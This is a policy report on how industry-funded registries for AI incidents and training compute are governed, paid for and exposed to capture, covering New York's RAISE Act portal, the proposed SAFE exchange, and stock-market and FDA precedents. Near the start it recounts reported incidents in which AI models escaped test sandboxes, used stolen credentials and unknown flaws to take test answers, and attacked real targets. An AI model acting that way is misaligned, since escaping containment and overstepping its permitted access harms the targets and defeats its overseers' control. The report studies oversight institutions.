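# Industry-funded registries for AI incident reports and compute data: governance, reliability and the risk of capture

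## What an industry-funded registry is, and which ones exist for AI

A registry is a standing database to which firms submit reports under common rules. In an industry-funded registry, the same firms also pay for it, either through a levy (a compulsory charge on regulated firms) or by financing a body they set up themselves. Finance, energy, medicine and pollution control have long had such schemes. In artificial intelligence they date from 2026. In November, New York State opened a portal where the largest developers of advanced AI models must register and report serious incidents. These developers must also cover the cost of running it. An alliance of technology companies has proposed a voluntary exchange called SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange.

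This report covers registries for two kinds of information, incidents and training compute. Incidents include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for how powerful the model may be. Industry funding creates a conflict of interest because the firms that pay for the database and supply its data are the same firms whose failures it should record.

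### Why anyone wants a shared record

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) during an internal test of hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later Anthropic made a similar disclosure about three of its own models. Because of a faulty configuration, they had internet access while Anthropic was testing them, and they attacked targets, in one case reaching the systems of a real security company. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) recounts both episodes. In each case, the company that developed the models disclosed the incident itself. OpenAI has since promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News'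 *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, but a company that reports its own incidents also chooses which ones to publish and how to describe them.

Even a candid company has incomplete information about incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of applications built on a model, so that no single organisation can see them all. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries treat near misses as a routine part of detection. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, for *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that near misses would be the most valuable thing an exchange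 could collect, because an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Krell added that the software industry's existing system for reporting flaws suits such cases poorly, because when a model finds access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no flaw to assign a number to.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the state's AI law its final form, opens with findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers gave consistent or sufficient information. Legislators wanted prompt reports so that the state itself could notice when dangerous capabilities emerge.

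Compute matters to the state mainly because it determines who is covered. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A regulator who cannot see the count has to take the developer's word on whether a model exceeds the threshold. As written, the statute does not require developers to report compute to the new registry. Their disclosure statements must give names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, though the office that receives the statements may ask for more. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record their computing assumptions in an internal memo. SAFE is a proposal about incidents.

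The New York statute states the purpose of the charge, which is to defray the cost of administering the law, but not why the firms should be the ones to pay. The general case for a levy is that these companies' activities make the supervision necessary, so taxpayers should not have to fund it, and that an office with its own income does not have to win its budget from legislators each year. A voluntary exchange has no one but its members to fund it. They pay because they hope to learn from each other's failures, and perhaps because they would rather design the reporting rules themselves than have rules imposed on them.

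### Who controls the record

Industry-funded registries can differ widely in who controls them. The table compares the three industry-funded forms with two that are funded in other ways. The operator is the body that runs the database from day to day.

| Form | What obliges firms to report | Who pays | Operator | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public office paid by levy | Law | Regulated firms | Government office | New York's RAISE portal |
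| Database that the law requires and the industry owns | Law | Mostly the industry | A company or association owned by the industry | None |
| Member exchange | Members' agreement | Members | A body that the members set up or choose | SAFE (proposed) |
| State-run portal without a levy | Law | Taxpayers | Government office | California's portal |
| Public database built from news reports | Nothing | Non-profits and public bodies | Researchers, volunteers or an international organisation | AI Incident Database |

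In New York's version, the state holds the formal power. Officials write the forms, read the reports and can seek penalties, and a developer that dislikes the rules can escape them only by leaving the New York market. Any influence firms have must come through other channels, such as lobbying over definitions.

In an industry-owned database, the regulator and the industry divide control. A well-known example is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of orders and trades in American stock markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission required the exchanges to build it under a 2012 rule, and the exchanges own it together with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The Commission decides what the system must contain and approves changes to the plan, while the owners hire the contractors and manage the spending. AI has no such database yet, but it is an obvious compromise for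 a government that wants the data and does not want to build the system.

In a member exchange, the participants decide what counts as an incident, who may read the reports and what happens to a member that withholds them, and any member can leave.

California collects AI incident reports through a public portal and does not charge developers a levy to fund it. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the law firm Alston & Bird dates to 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The portal takes reports of critical safety incidents, the legal category of event that a developer must report, and periodic summaries in which large developers assess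 the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. New York copied much of this, including the definition of an incident. California is therefore a useful comparison, because much the same reports go to a state office that is not funded by the developers who submit them.

Databases built from news reports don't need the companies' cooperation. Sidhu and colleagues describe the main ones. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor tracks reports of harm in reputable media, while the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, also accept submissions from the public. These databases can include only what someone outside the company has noticed, and AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires that it has become public. None of them will include, for example, an AI agent's failed attempt to get past access controls inside a laboratory.

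### New York's RAISE Act and its portal

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes bringing the act closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum issued with the signature, in which the governor objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the changes on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the chronology in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The changes repealed the first version and replaced it with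 a new article, which developers now have to follow, so descriptions of the act from the winter of 2025–26 can mislead.

The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs, called an assessment. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

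Oversight went to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with California's choice of an emergency-management agency and notes the department's reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that department staff with experience in technology regulation were already working on the law and that more hires would follow.

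The portal opened in November, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use it to register by 1 January. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported that a research centre was launched alongside it at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. On 17 November the state's Attorney General, who can sue for penalties under the act, announced an AI enforcement unit. New York will therefore divide registration, technical review and enforcement among three separate institutions. The levy pays for administering the act.

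### SAFE and the companies outside it

SAFE grew out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and about two dozen other organisations launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the SAFE draft for comment. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) names the drafters, who came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which was one of the victims of the July incidents.

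Under the draft, members would give SAFE confidential reports of incidents and near misses. SAFE would analyse them, make sure affected organisations are told, look for safeguards that keep failing in the same way, and publish recommendations. It would be a neutral body that no single vendor controls. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

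Its drafters model it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other aviation workers send voluntary, confidential reports. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an AI agent, which has access to everything the agent does, would serve as the flight recorder. This analogy conflates two institutions, since the reporting system relies on what people choose to report, while official accident investigators use flight recorders. NASA runs the reporting system and the Federal Aviation Administration funds it. Because pilots and airlines neither own it nor pay for it directly, its record is weak evidence of how an exchange run by its own members would behave.

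Nvidia passed responsibility for the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, The Stack reported. Early that month, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as the current request for comments, and the exchange does not seem to have opened since. In October, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them for membership. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) noted that the alliance's own list still lacked Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

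That gap is serious because the two developers whose models caused the July incidents are both missing. Cybersecurity Dive therefore questioned how widely the guidelines would be adopted. An exchange without these developers could still gather reports from companies that use AI agents or are attacked by them, but it would lack the two developers' own accounts.

The absent companies do share some information elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, with Microsoft in 2023. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described the three using it to detect attempts to copy their models by training rival models on their answers. This is a kind of member exchange, and it is easy to sustain because the companies are pooling evidence about what outsiders do to them and each has a commercial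 reason to contribute. Getting companies to report their own models' misconduct to competitors is much harder. In September the same three companies were also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body need not keep a registry, but it may well define what one records.

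### What would count as capture

Capture occurs when firms steer the public-interest body that oversees them towards their own interests. People often use the word loosely for any regulator whose decisions please an industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, scholars of American regulation, proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should first define the public interest specifically enough for others to dispute the definition. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately sought the shift through actions that could plausibly have caused it. Lobbying that doesn't change policy fails this test, as does a decision that suits the firms but that they did nothing to obtain.

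Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit without eliminating it. A registry might still be worth having if its members' influence causes it to miss a third of incidents, but it might not be if it produces reassuring totals that legislators rely on.

The evidence on the rewriting of the RAISE Act does not prove capture, which shows how demanding the test is. The legislature identified a public interest when it wrote that authorities need to hear promptly of emerging risks. The change in what counts as a safety incident may be a shift away from that interest. According to Jones Walker's summary, the first version included unauthorised use of a frontier model, while the final one includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained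 model) only where death or bodily injury results. A theft of the weights that killed or injured no one could therefore go unreported. But the agreed amendments also created the oversight office, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. In the same release, Assemblymember Alex Bores spoke of "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill. His remark is testimony that the industry fought the bill, but it does not establish that the industry obtained this definition, and the wish to match California explains the wording at least as well.

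SAFE raises a different difficulty. As a private exchange, it has no public mandate that industry could steer it away from, so the main concern is its effect on public rules. Weatherford was open about the motive, telling Tech.eu that with new AI laws under discussion Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this conversation". SAFE's recommendations could also enter the law, because New York requires large developers to describe how they build "industry consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, and the recommendations could become such practices.

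Capture is also different from honest error and under-reporting. An engineer makes an honest error by misjudging whether a model's deception was serious enough to report, or by accidentally leaving a training run out of the compute total. Under-reporting is the share of reportable events or quantities that never reaches the registry. Some of it is innocent, because firms cannot report what they have not noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Firms also under-report deliberately. A firm that hides an incident from a regulator that wants to know about it has broken the rules, but the regulator may not be captured at all. It becomes capture when firms get the rules changed so that the incident no longer counts, or get the regulator to stop looking. Error, under-reporting and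 capture can all leave a database with very few entries, so they can be hard to tell apart from outside.

No AI registry has run long enough for anyone to compare them. New York's duties have not begun, and DIGIT's first annual report will cover the period up to January 2028. SAFE is a draft. California's portal has been open for less than a year, and its reports are confidential. The evidence therefore has to come from older schemes in other industries. Some of these have decades of records and, more usefully, outside measurements that can be used to check what firms reported. They mostly cover many firms and events that are easier to count, such as trades, deaths or tonnes of gas. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and people still disagree about what counts as an incident. The older findings about incentives are therefore the most applicable to AI, and those that depend on large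 numbers of firms or events are the least.

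## How the cost is divided, and what paying buys

### New York's levy and its budget

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows large frontier developers to operate in the state only if they pay "the required share". The Department of Financial Services charges these developers "in pro rata shares" for the expense of administering the act, including "all direct and indirect costs".

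The clause does not cap the charge. It divides the total among firms pro rata, meaning in proportion, but does not specify in proportion to what. New York law is more specific about insurers, which the same department charges in proportion to the premiums they collect. For AI developers, the department could use revenue, training compute, the number of frontier models or the hours its officials spend on each company, and each measure would divide the total differently. An equal split is also possible, though it fits the term "pro rata" less well.

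Indirect costs could be a large part of the total. Asrow (2026), the acting superintendent of the department (DFS), described DIGIT in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". According to WRFA, the state's technology office and its homeland security division also helped to prepare for the law. Someone will have to decide how much of these bodies' spending on salaries, software and office space to charge to developers under the RAISE Act.

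DIGIT can set the formula for dividing the cost by regulation, because section 1429 lets it make rules to implement the act, but it does not appear to have done so. The National Law Review's compliance guide, written in late November after the portal had opened, says developers will owe assessments but gives neither a formula nor an amount. The department has a precedent in cryptocurrency. CoinGeek reported that the department proposed a regulation to charge digital-asset firms for their supervision, took public comments and then adopted it. If officials follow the same course for AI, developers and the public will be able to comment on the formula before developers have to pay under it.

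The press figure of $10.4 million for carrying out the law matches a line in the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026 27 adopted budget report*. Legislators gave DIGIT that sum after the governor had asked for $21.2 million. The larger sum was for 32 new staff to oversee data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) as well as frontier AI developers, according to the New York State Assembly's *2026 YellowBook* (2026), an analysis of the governor's request. Legislators then dropped the proposed rules for data brokers, which may account for much of the cut, although the budget report does not give a reason.

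The $10.4 million appropriation authorizes spending; it does not set the amount the state will collect from developers. DIGIT may do work unrelated to the RAISE Act, which developers should not have to pay for under section 1428. On the other hand, the indirect costs may be in other parts of the state budget. The figure is also a poor guide to later years. New York's financial year runs from April to March, so the appropriation covers nine months of preparation and only three months in which the act's duties apply.

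### Choosing a levy key

A hypothetical example shows how each firm's payment depends on the key used to divide the cost. Suppose six firms pay the full $10.4 million and account for 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of their combined compute use. The last column shows what happens if firm A reports only half its compute and the others report truthfully.

| Firm | True share of compute | Equal key | Compute key | Compute key, A reports half |
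|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $1.73m | $4.16m | $2.60m |
| B | 25% | $1.73m | $2.60m | $3.25m |
| C | 15% | $1.73m | $1.56m | $1.95m |
| D | 10% | $1.73m | $1.04m | $1.30m |
| E | 5% | $1.73m | $0.52m | $0.65m |
| F | 5% | $1.73m | $0.52m | $0.65m |

Firm A's share falls to 25 per cent, because it now reports 20 units out of a total of 80. It saves $1.56 million, which its five rivals together pay instead. They have good reason to object, but if the registry keeps compute figures confidential, they cannot tell that A's figure is wrong. If all six firms halved their figures, every bill would stay the same and the accounts would look normal, but the registry would record only half of the industry's true compute.

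Each firm's share of the levy should therefore not depend on an unchecked figure that the registry collects, because that gives firms a reason to distort the data the registry exists to gather. Charging by the number of incidents reported would be even worse, since each honest report would increase the firm's bill.

Revenue is safer in this respect. Accountants already audit it, and the state needs it anyway to decide which developers count as large. But the act measures the revenue of the whole corporate group. If the department used the same measure for the levy, a conglomerate like Google would pay far more than a company that only does AI, even if the specialist trained larger models and had more incidents. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but firms would again have to calculate the figure themselves, since a search engine with a model built into it has no obvious AI revenue.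 An equal key requires only a list of names, but a developer just over the threshold would pay as much as the largest in the world. In the example, firms E and F pay more than three times what they would pay under the compute key. A modest flat fee plus a charge that rises in broad revenue bands would probably be good enough, given the sums involved.

Those sums are small. A firm at the bottom of the legal category has revenue of just over $500 million, so $1.56 million would be about 0.3 per cent of its annual sales. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, it would be 0.003 per cent, or roughly 15 minutes of sales. An executive seems unlikely to approve a false filing to save that. It is more likely that, where the rules allow two defensible ways of counting compute, a finance department will tend to pick the cheaper one. Developers already have stronger motives for understating compute,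 including commercial secrecy and the wish to stay below 10^26 operations, and the levy would add to them.

New York's penalties would partly deter firms from reporting a false figure. For false information in a disclosure statement, section 1428 allows a penalty of $1,000 for each day that the firm fails to correct it. That is $365,000 over a full year, less than a quarter of what firm A saves. The section also allows a penalty equal to the assessments owed, which should make a false figure unprofitable for a firm that expects to be caught. Neither penalty applies to a compute figure unless DIGIT first adds one to the disclosure form, as the act permits. It is unclear how the state would proceed against a developer that does not register. A spokesperson gave no details when the portal opened, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas cualquier*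 (2026).

### When a payer has leverage

Suppose the same six firms ran a member exchange at the same cost and split that cost by compute. If firm A left, the others would have to pay two-thirds more each or cut the budget by 40 per cent. The exchange would also lose A's incident reports, which may well be the most useful ones it gets. The other members know this, so they will hesitate to adopt a reporting rule that A dislikes, even if A never threatens to leave. Where dues also buy board seats, A can also influence the rules through its votes.

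A firm that has to pay a levy can stop paying only by leaving the market. Few developers would leave New York to avoid a charge of this size or a duty to report incidents, and if one did, the state could spread the cost over the rest. Compulsory payment therefore removes the simplest kind of leverage, the threat to stop paying, but leaves other kinds in place because somebody still has to approve the budget.

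In New York the legislature decides how much DIGIT can spend, and it halved the governor's request for DIGIT's first budget before the office had hired anyone full-time. There is no evidence that AI developers sought the cut. DIGIT can charge its costs to developers but still needs the legislature's permission to incur them, so the usual argument for a levy, that it frees an office from asking politicians for money, applies only in part. A developer that wanted less oversight would have two reasons to lobby for a small appropriation, since it would face both a lower bill and fewer officials. But legislators have less reason to cut an office that the industry pays for, because doing so saves taxpayers little or nothing.

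Multi-year budgets would protect an office like this from being punished for an unpopular investigation. A reserve would help cover the shortfall if one large firm among the six payers paid late or disputed its bill in court. Without savings, the office would have to stop hiring until the case ended. The American law on drug-review fees, discussed below, provides for a reserve worth several weeks of operating costs. Section 1428 mentions neither reserves nor multi-year funding, and because it allows charges only to defray operating expenses, a developer could plausibly object to paying for savings.

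### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Charging an industry for a database can go wrong even when nobody doubts that the government may require the data. The best-documented example is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a stock-market database. The Securities and Exchange Commission ordered it two years after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Officials had needed months to work out who had traded what. The exchanges and FINRA own the database through a company, Consolidated Audit Trail LLC, and their representatives form the committee that manages it. Brokers must send it their records, but they own no part of it and have only an advisory role.

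The owners' first contractor, Thesys Technologies, fell behind schedule. In 2019 they replaced it with a subsidiary of FINRA, so FINRA became the main supplier as well as an owner. When the Commission approved the scheme in 2016, estimates for running the central database ranged from roughly $37 million to $55 million a year, but by 2024 the annual budget was well over $200 million. The largest item was cloud computing, because the system has to store and link many billions of records a day.

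Even these sums are small compared with what the industry spends on reporting. In 2016 the Commission estimated that the whole scheme, including the work that brokers and exchanges do to prepare their own records, would cost about $1.7 billion a year. An AI developer that monitors its models properly, investigates what it finds and has lawyers check each report will probably also spend more on that work than on its share of $10.4 million.

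For years the exchanges and FINRA financed the database themselves, largely through loans to the company, and expected to recover the money from brokers later. Several proposals for sharing the cost failed. In September 2023 the Commission approved a plan that charged for every share traded and split the charge equally between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange (or FINRA, for trades off the exchanges). A broker could not easily shrink its bill by leaving trades out, because the other broker and the market also keep records of each trade. No one outside an AI developer routinely keeps a comparable record of its training runs, though cloud providers could in some cases.

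The funding order allowed exchanges to pass their third of the cost on to their members, the brokers, who could then end up paying for everything. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, challenged the order in court. On 25 July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for them and struck it down. The judges found that the Commission had not adequately justified letting exchanges shift the whole cost to brokers, and that it had relied on its 2016 economic analysis although costs had since multiplied. They delayed the effect of the ruling for 60 days so that the Commission could respond. The ruling left the audit trail in place but reopened the question of who pays for it, thirteen years after the Commission had ordered the system.

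The brokers had a point about incentives, because an owner that controls the spending but can pass on the full bill has little reason to look for savings. An industry-owned AI database would run the same risk if a few large developers managed it and smaller ones paid. New York's arrangement also separates those who spend from those who pay, but the spenders are officials who need the legislature's approval and earn nothing from a larger system.

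The cost history has little bearing on a registry of AI incidents, which might receive a few hundred reports a year and could keep them on a single ordinary server. Its storage costs will not multiply as they did in the stock market. The legal history is more relevant. Courts in New York can also annul an agency's decision if they find it arbitrary, and frontier developers can afford good lawyers. If DIGIT picks a levy key, it would be wise to publish its reasons and an estimate of each group's costs, and to revisit both when the budget changes. Otherwise a dispute over a trivial amount of money could hold up the whole office's income.

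### Drug-review fees

The longest-running argument about what paying buys is about medicines. Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to review new drugs, mostly because it had too few staff. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), companies agreed to pay fees and the agency agreed to work to deadlines. Fees now cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs.

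PDUFA resembles a levy in that companies must pay the fees to sell a new drug in America, but the law expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the agency's performance goals with industry representatives, and Congress receives the agreed goals in a letter along with the proposed fees. A typical goal is to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. Although no company can withhold its fees to protest a rejected drug, the industry as a whole has a strong say in how the agency measures its success, and the agency would lose a large part of its workforce if a renewal failed.

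The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that approval times for standard new drugs had roughly halved since 1993. It also found that the FDA held back other activities in tight years, because it had to spend a minimum amount of its ordinary budget on drug review to keep collecting fees. Until 2002 the agency could not use the fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale, so drug review grew, as companies wanted, but the safety monitoring that might embarrass them did not.

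In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. They found that FDA approvals bunched in the last two months before the review deadline. Compared with similar drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. For withdrawals, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

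Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter published in 2012 with Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall, used a broader set of safety problems and again found both the bunching and the higher rate of problems afterwards. It also drew on records of the FDA's advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review. The second study makes data errors a less likely explanation, but it cannot fully rule out that difficult drugs reach the deadline more often because they take longer to review.

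Comparisons of whole periods are less clear. The Government Accountability Office found that 3.10 per cent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 had been withdrawn for safety reasons, against 3.47 per cent of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a difference too small to mean much. Cassie Frank and colleagues, in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (2014), also counted black-box warnings and followed drugs for up to 16 years. They found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the act received a warning or were withdrawn, compared with 21.2 before it. Part of that rise could be because the agency had become more willing to issue warnings.

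Defenders of the fees say this is the wrong test, because sick people also die while waiting for drugs to be approved. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under PDUFA had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on assumptions meant to exaggerate the harm from unsafe drugs, they put the loss at about 56,000 years. If these estimates are roughly right, the fees served patients well overall, and any influence the industry gained was at most what Carpenter and David Moss call weak capture.

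*Approval Times for New Drugs*, a 2003 paper by Carpenter and three other colleagues, found that the number of FDA staff explained the faster approvals and that the source of the money mattered much less. On this reading, Congress could have bought the same speed with taxes, and the later safety problems came from deadlines, which a publicly funded agency can also have. This seems the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence, and it suggests that industry money was dangerous chiefly because it came with terms that the industry had helped to write.

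The comparison with AI is loose. A drug company pays for a decision it badly wants, and it loses sales with each month of delay. New York's act does not require DIGIT to approve a model before release, so developers have no similar reason to hurry DIGIT and might even prefer it to be slow. The levy also has no expiry date or scheduled negotiation, so developers have less bargaining power than drug companies, which negotiate their fees every five years. If legislators later gave DIGIT a multi-year budget to protect it from annual cuts, they should keep its performance goals out of any negotiation over the fees.

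The old restriction on monitoring drugs after approval has a closer parallel in section 1428, which makes developers pay for administering the act's obligations. Those obligations concern critical safety incidents, a narrow category that leaves out most near misses. DIGIT may include other information about model safety in its annual report, so the levy probably covers some wider research. But if DIGIT set up a serious programme to collect reports of near misses, a developer could argue that the levy does not cover it. DIGIT would then have to find the money elsewhere or first widen the reporting duties by regulation.

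## Who governs the registry, and what happens when reporters run it

Drug companies gained influence over the FDA by negotiating its performance goals. A registry depends on similar decisions, including what counts as an incident, who operates the registry, whom to hire, what budget to approve, what to publish and how to punish firms that break the rules. Control over one of these decisions can be enough to undermine the registry. Honest, well-paid staff cannot record an event that the definition excludes, and heavy penalties won't deter firms if the budget doesn't pay for investigators.

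### Who decides in New York and in SAFE

| Decision | New York | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | The legislature, with rules from DIGIT | Alliance members wrote the draft, and anyone can comment |
| Who takes part | Every developer above the legal thresholds | Organisations that agree to join |
| Operator | The legislature chose the Department of Financial Services | A neutral body, not yet named |
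| Staffing | The department | Not announced |
| Budget | The governor proposes, the legislature approves, developers pay | Not announced |
| Publication | DIGIT writes an annual public report | Members report on their own incidents, and SAFE issues recommendations |
| Sanctions | The Attorney General sues, and DIGIT enforces some duties itself | None announced |

DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, according to the insurance publisher IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The governor appoints the superintendent with the state Senate's consent, while voters elect the Attorney General. A developer would therefore have to win over several officials to make the law ineffective. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers.

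DIGIT's weak point is that it has no independent board to insulate it from the governor. A governor who wanted to please the industry could pick a superintendent who leaves posts unfilled and reads the law narrowly. Hochul has already shown how much one official can change, by signing the act only on condition that legislators rewrote it.

A lot will also depend on how officials interpret the reporting rules. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and DIGIT's staff will have to decide what "materially" means. The public can comment first if they define it by formal regulation, but outsiders may never get the chance if they do it in guidance or in a call with a company's lawyers. The department has already used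 guidance to set quarterly deadlines for developers' risk summaries, according to the National Law Review. That choice was harmless, but officials could narrow a definition in the same way.

Private donors could also gain influence by giving to the research centre at Binghamton, which will help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Unlike a firm that owes a levy, a donor can stop paying after an unwelcome finding. Publishing the donors' names and refusing gifts from developers and their main investors would deal with most of that risk.

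SAFE's drafters have so far announced an aim for its governance but no means of achieving it. The Linux Foundation wrote that SAFE should have independent governance representing groups from across AI, and that no single vendor or industry segment should control its findings. Its announcement did not describe a board, a voting rule or a source of income. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, lists a governance structure and an independent holder of the data among the things SAFE lacks. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how SAFE would stop a dominant vendor from softening a finding.

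The provisions on publication are more detailed, but they give members a lot of discretion. A member would have 30 days to publish a preliminary report on an incident, but Cybersecurity Dive quotes a qualification, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". If the member alone decides whether those constraints apply, it can delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

The drafters have commercial interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips on which others train models, Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Red Hat and Hugging Face build their businesses on open software and open models. The Open Secure AI Alliance calls open models "foundational to secure AI" on its website. If SAFE's reports showed that attackers mostly used open models, or that an expensive monitoring product rarely caught anything, many members would have reason to dislike that conclusion.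 Even without conspiring, a committee of them could ask for more evidence before publishing it. Under the draft, SAFE's processes should apply equally to open and proprietary systems, which is the right rule. But unless Google, OpenAI and Anthropic join, the members who apply it will mostly come from the side that favors open models.

### Seats and dues at the Linux Foundation

Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation partly to answer worries about control. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), Steven Vaughan-Nichols called it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed such a group, and wondered why Nvidia had not chosen a neutral host from the start. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* also described the transfer as a way to stop a single vendor from steering the alliance.

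At the Linux Foundation, a "neutral" project can be one where companies buy seats on the governing board that controls the budget. Its larger projects are often groups of companies set up this way. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that supports shared software for AI agents, has an unusually clear price list on its *Members* page. The prices are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

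| Level | Dues | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat, for at most eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

All eight platinum places are taken. Their benefits include influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new technical projects. This arrangement is common at the foundation. Under the 2021 charter of LF Edge, a project for computing outside central data centres, each top-tier member appoints a voting board member, while general members elect their representatives. The 2024 charter of FINOS, which hosts open-source software for finance, gives votes to its platinum members' representatives, its executive director and the chair of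 its technical committee.

If SAFE followed this pattern, Nvidia would have one vote among perhaps a dozen, however much it could pay. This would limit its influence better than votes in proportion to size. It would meet the drafters' aim for single vendors but not for industry segments, because eight technology companies could fill all eight guaranteed seats. A count of seats also misses ties between members. Nvidia, for instance, has invested in both Hugging Face and Mistral and supplies a good part of the industry. Public bodies would be associates, with no fee and no vote, which is close to what the SAFE draft offers governments as "non-controlling observers".

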